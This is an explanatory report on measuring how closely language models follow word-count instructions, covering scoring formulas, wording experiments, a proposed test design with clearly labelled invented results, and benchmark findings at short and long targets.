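A single extremely long answer can strongly affect both averages. Zhang and colleagues point out that a 2,000-word answer deviates from a 16-word target by 12,400%. If the other 99 answers in a set of 100 were perfect, that one answer would raise the average deviation from zero to 124%. The median, the middle value when the deviations are in order, would still be zero.

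### Passing and failing

The simplest way to judge whether a deviation is acceptable is to compare it with a tolerance. If the target is 300 words and the tolerance is 10%, answers of 240 and 360 words both fail.

*Ruler* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two such rules at once. It asks for a response with "a word count of" a given number, with no approximator. For a target of 300 words, its precise match accepts answers within 20 words of the target, and its flexible match accepts answers of more than 200 words and up to 400. The answers of 240 and 360 words both fail the precise match and pass the flexible one.

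The two rules give very different scores. In a July 2024 test with targets of 150, 300 and 500 words, GPT-4o matched the target 32% of the time under the precise rule and 69% of the time under the flexible one. Reporting only the 69% would mislead readers who didn't know that the flexible rule counts 201 words as a match for a 300-word target.

The precise ranges also don't grow in proportion to the target. They allow 13% either way at 150 words, about 7% at 300 and 10% at 500, so a model could do worse at 300 than at 500 just because the rule is stricter. A percentage tolerance avoids that problem for round targets.

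### Giving partial credit

A pass rate treats a 269-word answer and a 50-word answer as equally bad. Scores with partial credit distinguish them, but their formulas depend on judgements about which misses matter most.

The Length Score that Zhang and colleagues use for exact requests runs from 0 to 100. Writing LD for length deviation as a decimal, such as −0.2 for −20%, it is

- 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short
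- 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if the answer is on target or too long

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. In effect, each further 10% below the target multiplies the score by 0.61, and each further 10% above it multiplies the score by 0.82. The 240-word answer gets 100 × e^(−1), or 36.8, and the 360-word answer gets 100 × e^(−0.4), or 67.0. An answer would have to reach 450 words to score as badly as the one of 240.

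Zhang and colleagues penalize short answers more than long ones because a user can delete surplus text but has to write missing text. That suits an editor with a gap to fill, but not someone filling in a form with a character limit. The score's exponential shape also keeps one far too long answer from dominating the average, since no score can fall below zero.

The paper's formula gives 36.8 for an answer that is 50% too long, but its appendix gives 22.3, which would follow from a multiplier of 3 instead of 2. With 3, the 360-word answer would score 54.9. Published Length Scores should therefore include the multipliers used.

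The choice between absolute deviation and Length Score can reverse a ranking. On the exact requests in *LIFEBENCH*, Doubao-1.5-Pro missed by 23% on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 30%, but Claude had the better Length Score, 55.4 to 48.7. This is partly because Claude's deviation averaged 91% on the shortest target, 16 words. Misses that large raise an average deviation a great deal, but a Length Score can't fall below zero. Both models date from early 2025.

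The range score from Liu and colleagues starts from a range instead of a single number. An answer inside the range gets 1. Outside it, the score is

1 − 20 × R²

where R is the distance to the nearest end of the range, divided by the length at that end. The score never goes below 0. For a range of 270 to 330, the calculation for 240 words is R = 30 ÷ 270 = 0.111, which gives 0.75. For 360 words, R = 30 ÷ 330 = 0.091, which gives 0.83. Because R is squared, a near miss costs almost nothing: 265 words still gets 0.99. The score reaches zero at 209 words on the short side and 404 on the long side.

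Liu and colleagues average these scores into a Loose Score. They also report a Strict Score, which counts any score below 1 as 0, making it a pass rate.

| Measure, for a target of 300 | 240 words | 360 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length deviation | −20% | +20% |
| Absolute percentage deviation | 20% | 20% |
| Tolerance of 10% (270 to 330) | fail | fail |
| Precise match (within 20 words) | fail | fail |
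| Flexible match (above 200, up to 400) | pass | pass |
| Length Score, out of 100 | 36.8 | 67.0 |
| Range score for 270 to 330, out of 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

### Choosing a score for an approximate request

A score for an approximate request should give full credit to every length within the tolerance, but the Length Score doesn't. If the request is for around 300 words and the tolerance is 10%, an answer of 270 words complies but scores only 60.7. An answer of 375 words gets the same score, although it is 45 words over the limit. The formula was designed for requests like "exactly 300 words", where this scoring makes sense.

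The range score has the right shape and works with any range the tester chooses. If the user's readers accept 280 to 330 words, as in the invented survey of editors, the 240-word answer drops from 0.75 to 0.59 and the 360-word answer stays at 0.83. The heavier penalty for short answers then comes from what those readers accept, rather than from a multiplier someone else chose.

The range score has weaknesses as a headline figure. The number 20 in its formula is arbitrary, and the score is lenient. The three street-tree answers of 247, 290 and 330 words have an average range score of 0.95, although one of them fails. Their average Length Score is 69.3 out of 100, and their pass rate at 10% is 67%. A reader who saw these figures in separate papers and treated them all as success rates would conclude that the model with the 0.95 was far better, even though all three figures describe the same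 answers.

The range score also gives 270 and 300 words the same credit, although 300 is safer, so it doesn't show the risk when a model's answers cluster around 272. For approximate requests, the best main figure is therefore the pass rate at a tolerance chosen in advance, reported with the median signed deviation to show where the answers cluster. The range score is a useful addition when most answers fail and the tester wants to know whether a change brought them closer.

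### Length and quality

None of these measures assesses the text's content, so the word "tree" repeated 300 times would score perfectly on a request for 300 words. When Zhang and colleagues tested how much text models could produce, with targets of up to 32,768 words, they removed outputs with repeated content by hand. Removing exact copies doesn't catch points repeated in different words.

Efforts to improve a length score can also make the text worse. Yuan had AI models judge the usability of 60 answers from two 7-billion-parameter models without knowing which version they were reading. The judges rated 57 of the original answers usable, but only 36 after the two models had rewritten each answer in full to meet the requests it had failed. A tester who looked only at compliance would have recorded the rewriting as a clear success. The size of the drop may not carry over to current models,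 because these models were small, the requests weren't all about length, and no human checked the labels one by one.

Akinfaderin and colleagues used a model to score quality separately. Compared with a plain request for an exact length, their prompt telling models to count words raised the completeness score from 0.81 to 0.85 and left correctness almost unchanged (0.90 against 0.91). All the summaries were of one document, Amazon's 2023 shareholder letter, so this is only modest evidence that a summary can have both accurate length and good content.

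Editing is the easiest way to detect padding. If someone can cut 60 words from a 300-word answer without losing any information, the answer has 240 words of content, even though its length deviation is zero.

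## Testing whether a model misreads the request or misjudges its own length

Length deviation alone can't distinguish a misread request from a misjudged length. A 247-word answer to a request for around 300 words has the same deviation whether the model read 300 as a maximum or misjudged how much it had written. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change the wording of the request, or let the model check its word count, and see how the length changes.

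### The closest published comparisons

The obvious experiment is to give a model the same task in three versions, asking for "around 300 words", "exactly 300 words" and just "300 words". No known study has done this in English, or in Chinese with 左右 or 大约. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of other wordings.

Reddy and colleagues found that Gemma-3 came closer to the target length when asked to write "in exactly N words" than "in N words". The lengths alone fit two explanations. Gemma-3 may have read the bare number as approximate, or it may have read both requests the same way, with "exactly" making it give length more weight against other aims, such as covering all of a paper's findings.

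The blog post *Quick Prompt Engineering Tip 2* describes an informal test of models from 2024. When asked for an exact number of words, the models wrote answers 10–15% too long. When asked for "at most X words", they consistently stayed under the limit, and when asked for "at least 100 words", they wrote between 119 and 238. The models evidently distinguished a maximum from a target. The post includes no results for "around".

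### The same requirement in different words

The most careful study of wording is *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, which introduces a test suite called WISE. It covers exact requests and very short answers. The suite has 100 simple tasks, such as "Name the largest planet in the solar system", each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models from seven companies did each task three times for each wording. The same program counted the words in every answer by splitting it at spaces, so only the phrasing of the length instruction changed.

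The main results cover eleven of the models. The researchers left out two Gemini models whose saved answers were only about three words long whatever the target length, possibly because the test software failed to read their full output.

| Length instruction | Answers with exactly N words |
| --- | --- |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
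| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2% |
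| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

Four of these figures (36.9%, 34.0%, 25.2% and 18.7%) come from a second round, in which the plain "exactly N words" scored 49.2%. This was close to its first-round score, so the large gaps are unlikely to be noise.

Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain the gaps, because "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain instruction. In a further comparison with nine models, compliance was 54.9% for the plain instruction and 48.2% for a longer positive version, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words". Moving the number to the end, as in "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", lowered compliance to 36.7%, although this wording is also positive.

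The effect of the wording also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when the number came at the end, but scored 83.0% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 60% when the number came at the end, but dropped to 44.7% with the "avoid" wording.

#### Whether the models misread or miscounted

Miscounting alone can't explain these gaps, since the tasks and targets were the same throughout. Some failures don't look like miscounting. When asked for exactly five words, DeepSeek Chat replied "Jupiter is the largest planet." When told to use no word count except five, it replied "Jupiter". It is unlikely to have mistaken one word for five, since it could write a correct five-word sentence. Across the eleven models, 9.3% of answers to the second wording had at most two words, compared with 0.5% for the plain wording.

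Other failures were much smaller. With the plain wording, the average error was 0.71 words across all answers, or about 1.4 words per failed answer, which a miscount could easily cause. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", the same calculation gives about 4 words per failed answer.

The wording also affected whether the misses were too short or too long. "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" produced 52.1% short answers and 13.9% long ones. In the same round, "Avoid using any number of words other than N" produced 33.7% short and 38.4% long. A tester who saw only one of these results could misjudge whether the models tend to write too little.

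People had little trouble understanding the instructions. Five annotators judged whether the plain wording and five of the "avoid" and "no other" wordings required exactly N words, and at least 90% of the judgements for each wording were yes. All five annotators said yes to both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" at every target, but the models complied with the second 12.2 percentage points less often. The annotators didn't judge the version with the number at the end.

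None of this proves that the models misread the request and aimed at a different range. A model could represent the requirement correctly and still give it too little weight. A related test on keywords offers a stronger hint of misreading. When asked to use a given keyword exactly once, models complied 77.4% of the time if the instruction was phrased positively and 44.3% of the time if it was phrased with "avoid", and they mostly failed by leaving the keyword out. They may have taken "avoid" to apply to the keyword itself.

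#### A range instead of an exact number

The closest WISE came to testing an approximate length instruction was a request for 8 to 12 words, or 10 words plus or minus 20%. Six models complied 89.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 85.8% when told not to fall outside the range and 80.6% when told to avoid falling outside it. The difference between the first two could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored at least 98.7% with all three wordings, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 73.7% to 49.3%.

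A wider target therefore makes wording matter less, though for some models it still matters a lot. But the instruction stated both ends of the range, so the models didn't have to work out how much leeway the user would allow, as they would with "around 10 words."

#### Rankings and limits

Wording can also change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction, but with "Use no word count except N" it fell to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Among pairs of models that weren't tied under either wording, 24.1% swapped order. A ranking based on one wording therefore partly reflects how well each model performs with that wording.

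All the WISE length instructions were in English, and the answers were about a sentence long. At these targets, one extra word is an error of 8–20%, whereas with a 300-word target an answer can be 30 words off and still be within 10%. The compliance rates therefore can't predict results at 300 words. The wordings also differed in several ways, including length, word choice and sentence structure, so it is unclear which difference lowered compliance. Comparing "around" and "exactly" in otherwise identical sentences, with the number in the same place, would avoid this problem.

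### Vague length words without a number

Researchers have also tested vague length words on their own, such as "brief" and "short".

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, used one model to edit another model's prompts. Each edit, called an atomic concept edit, added, removed or replaced a single idea. The editing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, started from how-to questions such as "How to cook an omelette?" and tried to make the other model keep to a word limit. An edit succeeded if the answer had fewer than 50 words, but the editing model wasn't told that number.

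From about 2,500 edits, the system listed which strategies worked and which failed. The researchers repeated this for seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every list, the failures include vague words such as "brief" or "concise" used without a number or a structural limit. Low word counts and limits such as "a single paragraph" generally did better. The lists printed for GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano are the same, so the agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks.

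The lists help shorten answers. Edits made with a list brought GPT-5's answers under 50 words 86% of the time, compared with 33% for edits made without one. But the test can't show that a model disregarded "brief", because the program would have counted a 70-word omelette recipe as a failure even though it is brief by most standards.

The same problem undermines a finding about ranges. According to the list for GPT-5-mini, the model tended to ignore requests such as 50–75 words. But every answer in that range has at least 50 words, so the program would have recorded answers that met the request as failures. Kalibhat and colleagues don't test "around" or "about", and their results can't be used to show that models follow exact numbers better than ranges.

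Average lengths give a fairer picture of how vague words affect length. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025), "short" summaries averaged 127 words and "long" ones 343, though individual summaries varied a good deal, with a spread of 45 words for "short" and 84 for "long". A request for 100 words produced an average of 98. In "around 300 words", then, the number may well determine most of the length and "around" may change it only slightly, so a test has to be large enough to detect a small effect.

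### Separating the aim from the count

Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, measured models' estimates of their own length by having them write running counts into their text, such as "[20 words]". A wording comparison can show that the request matters, but it doesn't provide these estimates. The last count is the model's estimate of its final length. Comparing that estimate with the target shows how well the model aimed, and its difference from the true length shows how well the model counted.

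With signs kept, the two gaps add up to the length deviation. Let T be the target, A the actual length and E the model's own estimate. Then

(A − T) ÷ T = (E − T) ÷ T + (A − E) ÷ T.

The first term on the right is the aiming gap, and the second is the counting gap. The invented student asked for around 300 words and received 228 with the line "Word count: 301". The aiming gap is +0.3% and the counting gap is −24.3%, for a total of −24%. If the 301 is a genuine estimate, nearly all of the error came from counting.

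In tests with models from 2024, Yuan and colleagues found that counting contributed more to the error than aiming did. Their requests gave a precise length, which left little room for misreading, so the balance might differ for requests that say "around". They also found that frequent counting interfered with the writing and made models stop early, so it is better to ask a model to estimate its length after it has finished writing.

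### A test for "around 300 words"

A test that combines these ideas needs 20 topics that suit a 300-word text, such as why cities plant street trees. It also needs a tolerance chosen in advance, here 270 to 330 words.

1. **Ask for the range.** In a new conversation, ask "A user requests a text of around 300 words. What are the shortest and longest texts that would satisfy the user?" Repeat this 20 times.
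2. **Change the wording.** Use the sentence "Write ___ on why cities plant street trees" and fill the gap with "around 300 words", "exactly 300 words", "at most 300 words", "at least 300 words" or "between 270 and 330 words". Run each wording five times on each topic, which gives 100 answers per wording. Start a new conversation for every answer.
3. **Add a rewording.** Collect another 100 answers with "Write a text on why cities plant street trees that is exactly 300 words long". This shows how much the length changes when the meaning doesn't.
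4. **Ask for estimates.** Paste each answer into a new conversation, without the original request, and ask how many words it has.
5. **Provide a counter.** Repeat the second and third steps with a tool that counts the words in a draft, and let the model revise before it answers. The tool should return only the number, because a message such as "too short" would reveal the acceptable range.

The first step is the most direct but the least reliable, because a model's description of a range may not match the range it uses when writing. Models can also answer questions about numbers erratically. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgements, repeats a price question from Tsvilodub and colleagues with newer models. When Fred says that his new laptop cost $51, people give the literal $51 a probability of only about 19%. A Gemini model gave it 100% in every run, and GPT-5.2 about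 80% on average. Claude Opus gave it 90–95% in five of ten runs and rated every price the same in the other five. A single answer to the range question would therefore be weak evidence. The laptop question also has an implausible price and no word like "around", so it doesn't show that these models read "around 300" too literally.

The fourth step hides the request because a model that sees "300" may simply repeat it. However, judging the length of a finished text isn't the same as keeping track of it while writing. Xiao and colleagues found that the two kinds of error tend to go together, but a reasoning model might miscount as it writes and then count the finished text correctly, word by word. The counter in the fifth step helps with such cases. The tester should check the logs to confirm that the model used it.

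The test is also worth repeating with a less round target, such as 340. Tabach mixed round and irregular starting percentages in case the model had memorised typical responses to the round ones. A Chinese version of the test needs matched prompts and a character counter.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model's answers are too short when the prompt asks for "around 300 words". If the model is misreading the request, it is most likely treating 300 as a maximum.

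| Measurement | The model reads "around" as a ceiling | The model reads "around" correctly but miscounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range given for "around 300 words" | Ends at or near 300 | Extends above and below 300 |
| "Around 300" compared with "between 270 and 330" | Shorter with "around" | About the same |
| "Around 300" compared with "at most 300" | About the same | Usually longer with "around" |
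| Estimate of the finished answer | Close to the true count | Well above the true count |
| "Around 300" with a counter | Still too short | Close to 300 |

Comparing "around 300" with "between 270 and 330" is more informative than comparing it with "exactly 300", because the range allows the same leeway as "around" but the model doesn't have to guess it. "Exactly" might improve the length for another reason, such as prompting a reasoning model to count the words in its draft. If that is the whole explanation, the gap between "around" and "exactly" should mostly disappear once the model uses the counter for both.

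A model that falls back on a habitual length would instead write responses of similar length under all five wordings, including "at most" and "at least".

### Invented results for three models

All the figures in this table are invented. Each length is the average of 100 answers, five on each of 20 topics. In the first row, each end of the range is the median of 20 replies.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B | Model C |
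| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range given for "around 300 words" | 250–300 | 270–330 | 300–400 |
| Length for "around 300 words" | 262 | 246 | 298 |
| Length for "exactly 300 words" | 297 | 249 | 255 |
| Length for the reworded exact request | 290 | 244 | 251 |
| Length for "at most 300 words" | 258 | 231 | 242 |
| Length for "at least 300 words" | 334 | 268 | 306 |
| Length for "between 270 and 330 words" | 298 | 247 | 256 |
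| Estimate of the "around" answers | 265 | 298 | 350 |
| Length for "around 300 words", with a counter | 266 | 299 | 348 |

Model A misreads the request. It can write close to 300 words when the request gives an exact length or a range, and it estimates the length of its own "around" answers almost perfectly. But it writes about as much for "around 300" as for "at most 300", and a word counter barely changes that. Its aiming gap is −35 words and its counting gap is −3 words. The simplest remedy to try is stating a range in the request.

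Model B miscounts its own words. It gives a sensible range for "around 300" but writes about 250 words whether the request is approximate, exact or a range. It estimates that its 246-word answers have 298 words, so the aiming gap is −2 words (298 − 300) and the counting gap is −52 (246 − 298). With a counter, it writes almost exactly 300 words.

Model C makes both mistakes, and they cancel out. It interprets "around 300" as 300 or more and aims for about 350 words, an aiming gap of +50. But it overestimates how much it has written and stops at 298, a counting gap of −52. A test with only the "around" wording wouldn't reveal either mistake, because the average length looks right even though the model misread the request. Giving the model a word counter moves its answers further from 300, because it can then reach the length it was aiming for.

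#### How many runs are enough

Real results would be less tidy, so the tester has to work out which differences could be chance. Five answers on one topic tell you less than single answers on five topics, because they share whatever is peculiar to that topic. For the average difference between two wordings, the standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if the test were repeated, is

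√(V ÷ k + W ÷ (k × r))

where k is the number of topics and r is the number of runs per topic. V measures how much the true effect of the wording varies between topics, and W how much the difference varies from run to run.

Suppose the effect typically varies by 15 words between topics, so V is 225, and the difference typically varies by 40 words between runs, so W is 1,600. The table shows the standard error for four ways of collecting 100 answers per wording.

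| Topics | Runs per topic | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 15.5 words |
| 4 | 25 | 8.5 words |
| 20 | 5 | 5.2 words |
| 100 | 1 | 4.3 words |

One hundred runs of the street-tree request would be a poor test because they would mainly show how the model writes about street trees. One run on each of 100 topics gives the smallest error here but can't show how much answers to the same request vary. Twenty topics with five runs each is a reasonable compromise.

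With that design, a 95% confidence interval extends about 11 words either side of the measured difference. Model A's "exactly" answers are 35 words longer than its "around" answers, so the interval runs from about 24 to 46 words, well above the 7-word difference made by rewording the exact request. For Model B, the difference is 3 words and the interval runs from −8 to 14. The results don't rule out slight misreading by Model B, but even a 14-word effect would explain only about a quarter of its 54-word shortfall. Testing 80 topics instead of 20 would halve the width of the interval.

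## How far models miss, at short and long targets

When researchers asked models from early 2025 for exactly 256 or 512 words, the best ones missed by 6–10% on average and the median model by 24%, which would be 72 words on a 300-word request. Most models wrote too much at these targets, but many fell far short when asked for more than roughly 1,000 words. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from requests that set an upper limit, which some models keep to easily and others regularly exceed.

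### The LIFEBENCH test

*LIFEBENCH* is the broadest test of length instructions. Its 360 base tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, consist of 120 questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that could sensibly have either a short or a long answer, which excluded tasks such as translation. They gave each task ten length targets, doubling from 16 to 8,192, and set each target as an exact length, an upper bound and a lower bound. They ran the resulting 10,800 prompts on 26 models.

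On exact requests, 23 of the 26 models had an average Length Score below 60 out of 100. The other three were o3-mini (75.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). Models did much better on bounded requests, with 19 scoring above 90 on upper bounds and six on lower bounds.

The low average scores on exact requests are weak evidence of how models handle 300-word answers, because each average gives the 8,192-word target as much weight as the 256-word one. GPT-4o scored 49.1 overall, but averaged 67.0 on the seven targets up to 1,024 words and 7.4 on the three longer ones. At 256 words, only nine of the 26 models scored below 60.

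### Results near 300 words

The targets closest to 300 are 256 and 512. The table shows eight models' results on exact requests. The scores and average misses cover both languages and don't show whether an answer was too short or too long. The signed deviations are for English only.

| Model | Length Score at 256 | Average miss at 256 | English deviation at 256 | Length Score at 512 | Average miss at 512 | English deviation at 512 |
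| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 79.4 | 6% | +1% | 78.9 | 6% | +1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 79.1 | 9% | −1% | 72.4 | 10% | −6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.4 | 10% | +1% | 70.6 | 9% | −6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.8 | 10% | −1% | 73.3 | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 19% | +12% | 66.5 | 20% | +10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.4 | 21% | +7% | 63.4 | 22% | +21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 15% | +4% | 49.5 | 40% | +27% |
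| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 64.2 | 12% | −14% | 60.6 | 14% | −19% |

Most of the 26 models wrote English answers that were too long on average at both targets, and Chinese answers were usually even longer. Doubao-1.5-Pro was the clearest exception in English. A user who asked one of the models that wrote too much for exactly 300 words would therefore have been more likely to get 340 than 247, though this may not hold for a request for "around 300".

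Many users would be happy with answers that earn a mediocre-sounding Length Score in the 60s or 70s. At 256 words, Qwen3-235B missed the target by an average of only 10%, or about 26 words, but scored 72.8 because any miss lowers the score. The score also penalises short answers more than long ones, so Doubao-1.5-Pro scored lower than GPT-4o at 256 words even though its average miss was smaller, 12% against 19%. An editor who accepts answers within 10% of the target might well prefer Doubao.

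A model's average miss sets only loose limits on its pass rate. If o3-mini missed by 6% on average, at least 40% of its answers must have been within 10% of the target, because otherwise the misses above 10% would have pushed the average past 6%. The true share could be much higher. An average miss of 10% or more doesn't guarantee any minimum pass rate at a 10% tolerance.

### Very short and very long targets

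When the target is 16 words, even a small number of extra words is a large percentage error. In its reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overshot this target by 68% in English, or about 11 words. o3-mini missed it by 1% on average.

Large targets exposed a different problem. The signed deviations can be converted back into average lengths, and for GPT-4o's English answers they give:

| Words requested | Average words written |
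| --- | --- |
| 512 | about 560 |
| 1,024 | about 950 |
| 2,048 | about 1,110 |
| 4,096 | about 1,020 |
| 8,192 | about 980 |

Above 1,024 words, the target had almost no effect on how much GPT-4o wrote. A model can evidently follow length targets well up to some point and barely respond to larger ones.

o3-mini kept going for longer but then dropped abruptly. It averaged about 4,260 English words when the target was 4,096, and only about 1,640 when the target was 8,192. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at that length among the models in the first table, with about 6,800 English words, still 17% short. Models that developers had trained specifically for long texts did better than their base versions at 8,192 words, but worse at many shorter targets. LongWriter-GLM4-9B, for example, had an average miss of 48% at 256 words, compared with 29% for GLM-4-9B-Chat.

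#### Claimed and actual maximum output

All but a few of the models in *LIFEBENCH* fell well short of the maximum output length published by their developers. Zhang and colleagues asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or for a smaller number that roughly matched its token limit. Seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the requested length in the longest 10% of their outputs. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B did so in the longest 25%. The Qwen models had an easier task because their listed maximum was only 8,192 tokens.

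o3-mini, with a listed maximum of 100,000 tokens, wrote an average of about 4,600 words when asked for at least 16,384, and only about 1,000 when asked for at least 32,768. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a listed maximum of 65,536 tokens, averaged about 12,100 words for the larger request. Most of these models stopped on their own or refused long before they reached the listed maximum.

This matters little for a 300-word request, which is far below every model's maximum. But it means that a model's results at 300 words don't reliably predict its results at 8,000.

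### The task and the length of the input

The same target is harder to hit in some tasks than in others. Summarisation had the lowest Length Score for 19 of the 26 models, and creative writing had the highest for 14. Summaries did worst at the shorter targets, where the model had to condense a document of 10,000 to 15,000 words into very little space. At the longest targets they did better than the other tasks, but still badly.

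Summarization inputs are very long, so Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of input length from that of the task. They cut documents down to under 1,000 words, 1,000–5,000 words or more than 5,000 words, then asked models to continue the text to an exact length. Each model continued 16 documents per group at all ten target lengths. For 21 of the 26 models, the Length Score fell as the input grew, by up to 13.6 points.

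The paper's interpretation of this is inconsistent. Its main text treats long inputs as a cause of failure, while its appendix says that long inputs help somewhat with long targets by giving models more material. Both could be true if long inputs hurt at short targets and help at long ones, which would also fit the results for summaries. Either way, a model that keeps close to 300 words when writing about street trees might miss by more when summarising a 40-page report in 300 words, so a tester who cares about both kinds of task should include both.

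### Answers under a word limit

More recent data come from *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026), a study of political emphasis that also recorded response length. In July and August 2026, the researchers asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They set limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or no limit, and ran each combination five times. The table gives the average number of words per response.

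| Model | No limit | Limit 1,000 | Limit 200 | Limit 150 | Limit 100 | Limit 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 881 | 190 | 141 | 94 | 49 |
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 732 | 190 | 142 | 96 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 393 | 612 | 146 | 120 | 88 | 42 |
| GLM-5.2 | 382 | 587 | 168 | 133 | 92 | 44 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 373 | 571 | 163 | 126 | 86 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 504 | 185 | 140 | 92 | 45 |
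| Gemma 4 31B | 317 | 442 | 143 | 117 | 83 | 41 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 280 | 107 | 88 | 63 | 36 |

Most models stayed fairly close to word limits of up to 200, and three of them averaged at least 92% of the 200-word limit. Grok 4's responses were much shorter throughout. At the 1,000-word limit, average lengths varied more, from 280 to 881 words.

Every average is below the limit, which is acceptable because an upper-bound request allows any shorter answer. The averages can't show whether every answer complied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 49 words against a limit of 50, so some of its answers may well have been over.

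More surprisingly, the first two columns show that all eight models wrote more with a limit of 1,000 words than with no limit, from 1.4 times as much for Gemma 4 to 2.1 times as much for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their answers without a limit were already well below 1,000 words, so a pure upper limit should not have made them longer. The models seem to have treated the number partly as a hint about how much to write.

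A model that usually passes the test for misreading may still be misreading the request, and two models with the same misreading can produce very different lengths. Suppose models treat "around 300 words" as "at most 300", and their answers come as close to that limit as they did to a limit of 200. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3 would then average 285 words, within 10% of the target, so the misreading would barely show. Gemini 2.5 Flash would average about 219 and Grok 4 about 160.

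### Newer models that break the limit

Going over the limit becomes common with longer and more demanding tasks. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models a set of ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and asked each model for a planning brief covering twelve steps in no more than 3,000 words. The researchers cut off any excess before grading, but also published the original lengths.

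| Model | Average words | Shortest to longest | Briefs over 3,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482–2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146–2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 2,247–3,576 | 10 of 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,341 | 2,687–3,967 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846–7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326–6,940 | 30 of 30 |

Seven of the 20 models never exceeded the limit, while eleven exceeded it in more than half of their briefs. Unlike the short answers in the political study, these are real violations. A different way of counting words might bring some near misses under the limit, such as GPT-5.6 Luna's average of 3,034 words, but hardly an average of 5,239.

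Stronger models didn't always stay within the limit. Claude Opus 5 wrote better briefs than Claude Sonnet 5 but usually exceeded the limit, which Sonnet 5 never did. Extra reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash either. Its briefs averaged 4,922 words at the low reasoning setting and 5,453 at the high one, and all of them exceeded the limit.

The overruns may partly reflect a conflict between length and completeness. Without a limit, GPT-6 Astra wrote 7,084 words on average and scored higher, so the task has more useful content than 3,000 words can hold. Some models seem to exceed the limit to keep more of that content, while others leave content out to meet it. A 300-word piece on street trees creates much less conflict, although a prompt that asks for 300 words and lists ten points to cover might create just as much.

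The results also show that the GPT-4o figures are out of date. GPT-4o stopped at about 1,000 words, but GPT-6 Astra's briefs were about seven times as long when it had no length limit, so GPT-4o's plateau shouldn't be taken as a general limit.

### Reruns on newer models

No known rerun of *LIFEBENCH* tests the newest models with the original word and character targets. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, comes closest. It reuses the tasks but sets targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens. These are some of its results for requests for an exact length.

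| Model | Length Score | Average miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 135% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 47.8 | 131% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.5 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 53.2 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 91% |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with the original ones. The comparison would wrongly suggest that models had become much worse at controlling length. For targets from 32 to 1,024, GPT-4o missed by an average of 16% in the original test, which used words or characters, and 74% in the later one, which used tokens. The two teams may not have used the same version of GPT-4o, but the change of unit is the obvious explanation. People rarely specify length in tokens, so a model is unlikely to have learned how many its own answers contain.

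Comparisons within the table are safer. Reasoning raised the Length Scores of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude's average miss also grew, from 66% to 87%. This is probably because more answers landed close to the target while a few overshot it badly, and large overshoots affect the average miss far more than the score.

Another rerun, in *LARFT* (2026), tests a training method on open models and covers only targets under 4,000 words. That restriction alone can raise a model's score. Without the two longest targets, GPT-4o's original answers would score 60.7 instead of 49.1.

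### How much the length varies between runs

These averages don't show how much length varies between runs of the same prompt. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, measured this variation for very long texts. They asked models for documents with 5 to 500 sections and a minimum number of words per section, and ran each prompt five times. Their main measure is the standard deviation of the five lengths divided by their average.

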